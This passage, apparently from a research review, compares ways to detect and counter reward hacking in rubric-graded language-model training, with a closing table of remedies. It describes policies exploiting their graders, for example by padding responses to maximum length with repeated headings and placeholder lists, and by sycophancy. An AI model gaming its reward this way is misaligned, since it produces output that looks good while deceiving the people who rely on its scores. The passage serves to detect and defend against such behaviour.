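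Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalisation gap requires only the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to text, not a reference grader. It correlated with the reward from their panel of frontier models at 0.91 to 0.97, so developers could use it to decide when to stop a training run.

A measure that correlates strongly with the panel's reward can still warn too late, because two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly even if one turns down much later than the other. The panel's reward also depends on the rubric, so a measure that follows it closely is unlikely to reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

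Wang, Hao and colleagues had an automated agent read the training logs from their six CHERRL runs with planted biases and try to identify when the policy began to exploit the grader. They could check its answers because they had measured the onset themselves, but an ordinary run would have weaker biases and no such measurement.

Beigi and colleagues' Auditor can also detect exploits without changing the reward. They tested it on 500 good responses and 500 exploits that had all earned high scores. The reward model hardly distinguished between them, giving the good responses an average score of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21.

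Simple statistics can also help detect over-optimisation. Late in Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every response reached the maximum length, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting policies. An exposure audit can identify other likely exploits to track before training starts.

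The table compares the main remedies and detection methods. None of the studies in it tested a remedy while training a policy in multi-turn conversations.

| Method | What it needs | Failure it addresses | Tested on dialogue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | A rubric with enough criteria to leave some out | Exploiting criteria that never change | Final replies in HealthBench |
| Checking extracted values | Criteria with definite answers | Credit for missing or wrong facts | No, questions about images |
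| New criteria during training (*DR Tulu*) | A model that reads responses and writes criteria | New exploits and gaps in the rubric | Final replies in HealthBench, but mainly research answers |
| *RuACT* | Extra responses and finer criteria | Criteria that no longer separate responses | Final replies in HealthBench, and MT-Bench |
| *MetaRubric* | Evidence checks and a reference panel | Credit for absent content, and unclear criteria | Final replies in HealthBench |
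| Adversarial auditing | Access to the reward model's activations | Exploits of a learned grader | Yes, for sycophancy, with a scalar grader |
| Debate | An opponent that can expose mistakes | Errors the grader cannot find alone | Main experiment used maths |
| KL penalty | A copy of the starting policy | Moving too far from familiar text | Yes, with mixed results |
| Reference grader | A stronger grader with different weaknesses | Undetected decline in quality | Final replies in HealthBench |
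| Self-internalisation gap | The policy's log-probabilities | Training past the peak | Medical and science prompts |
| Log-reading agent | Detailed training logs | An unknown start of exploitation | Final replies in HealthBench, with planted biases |
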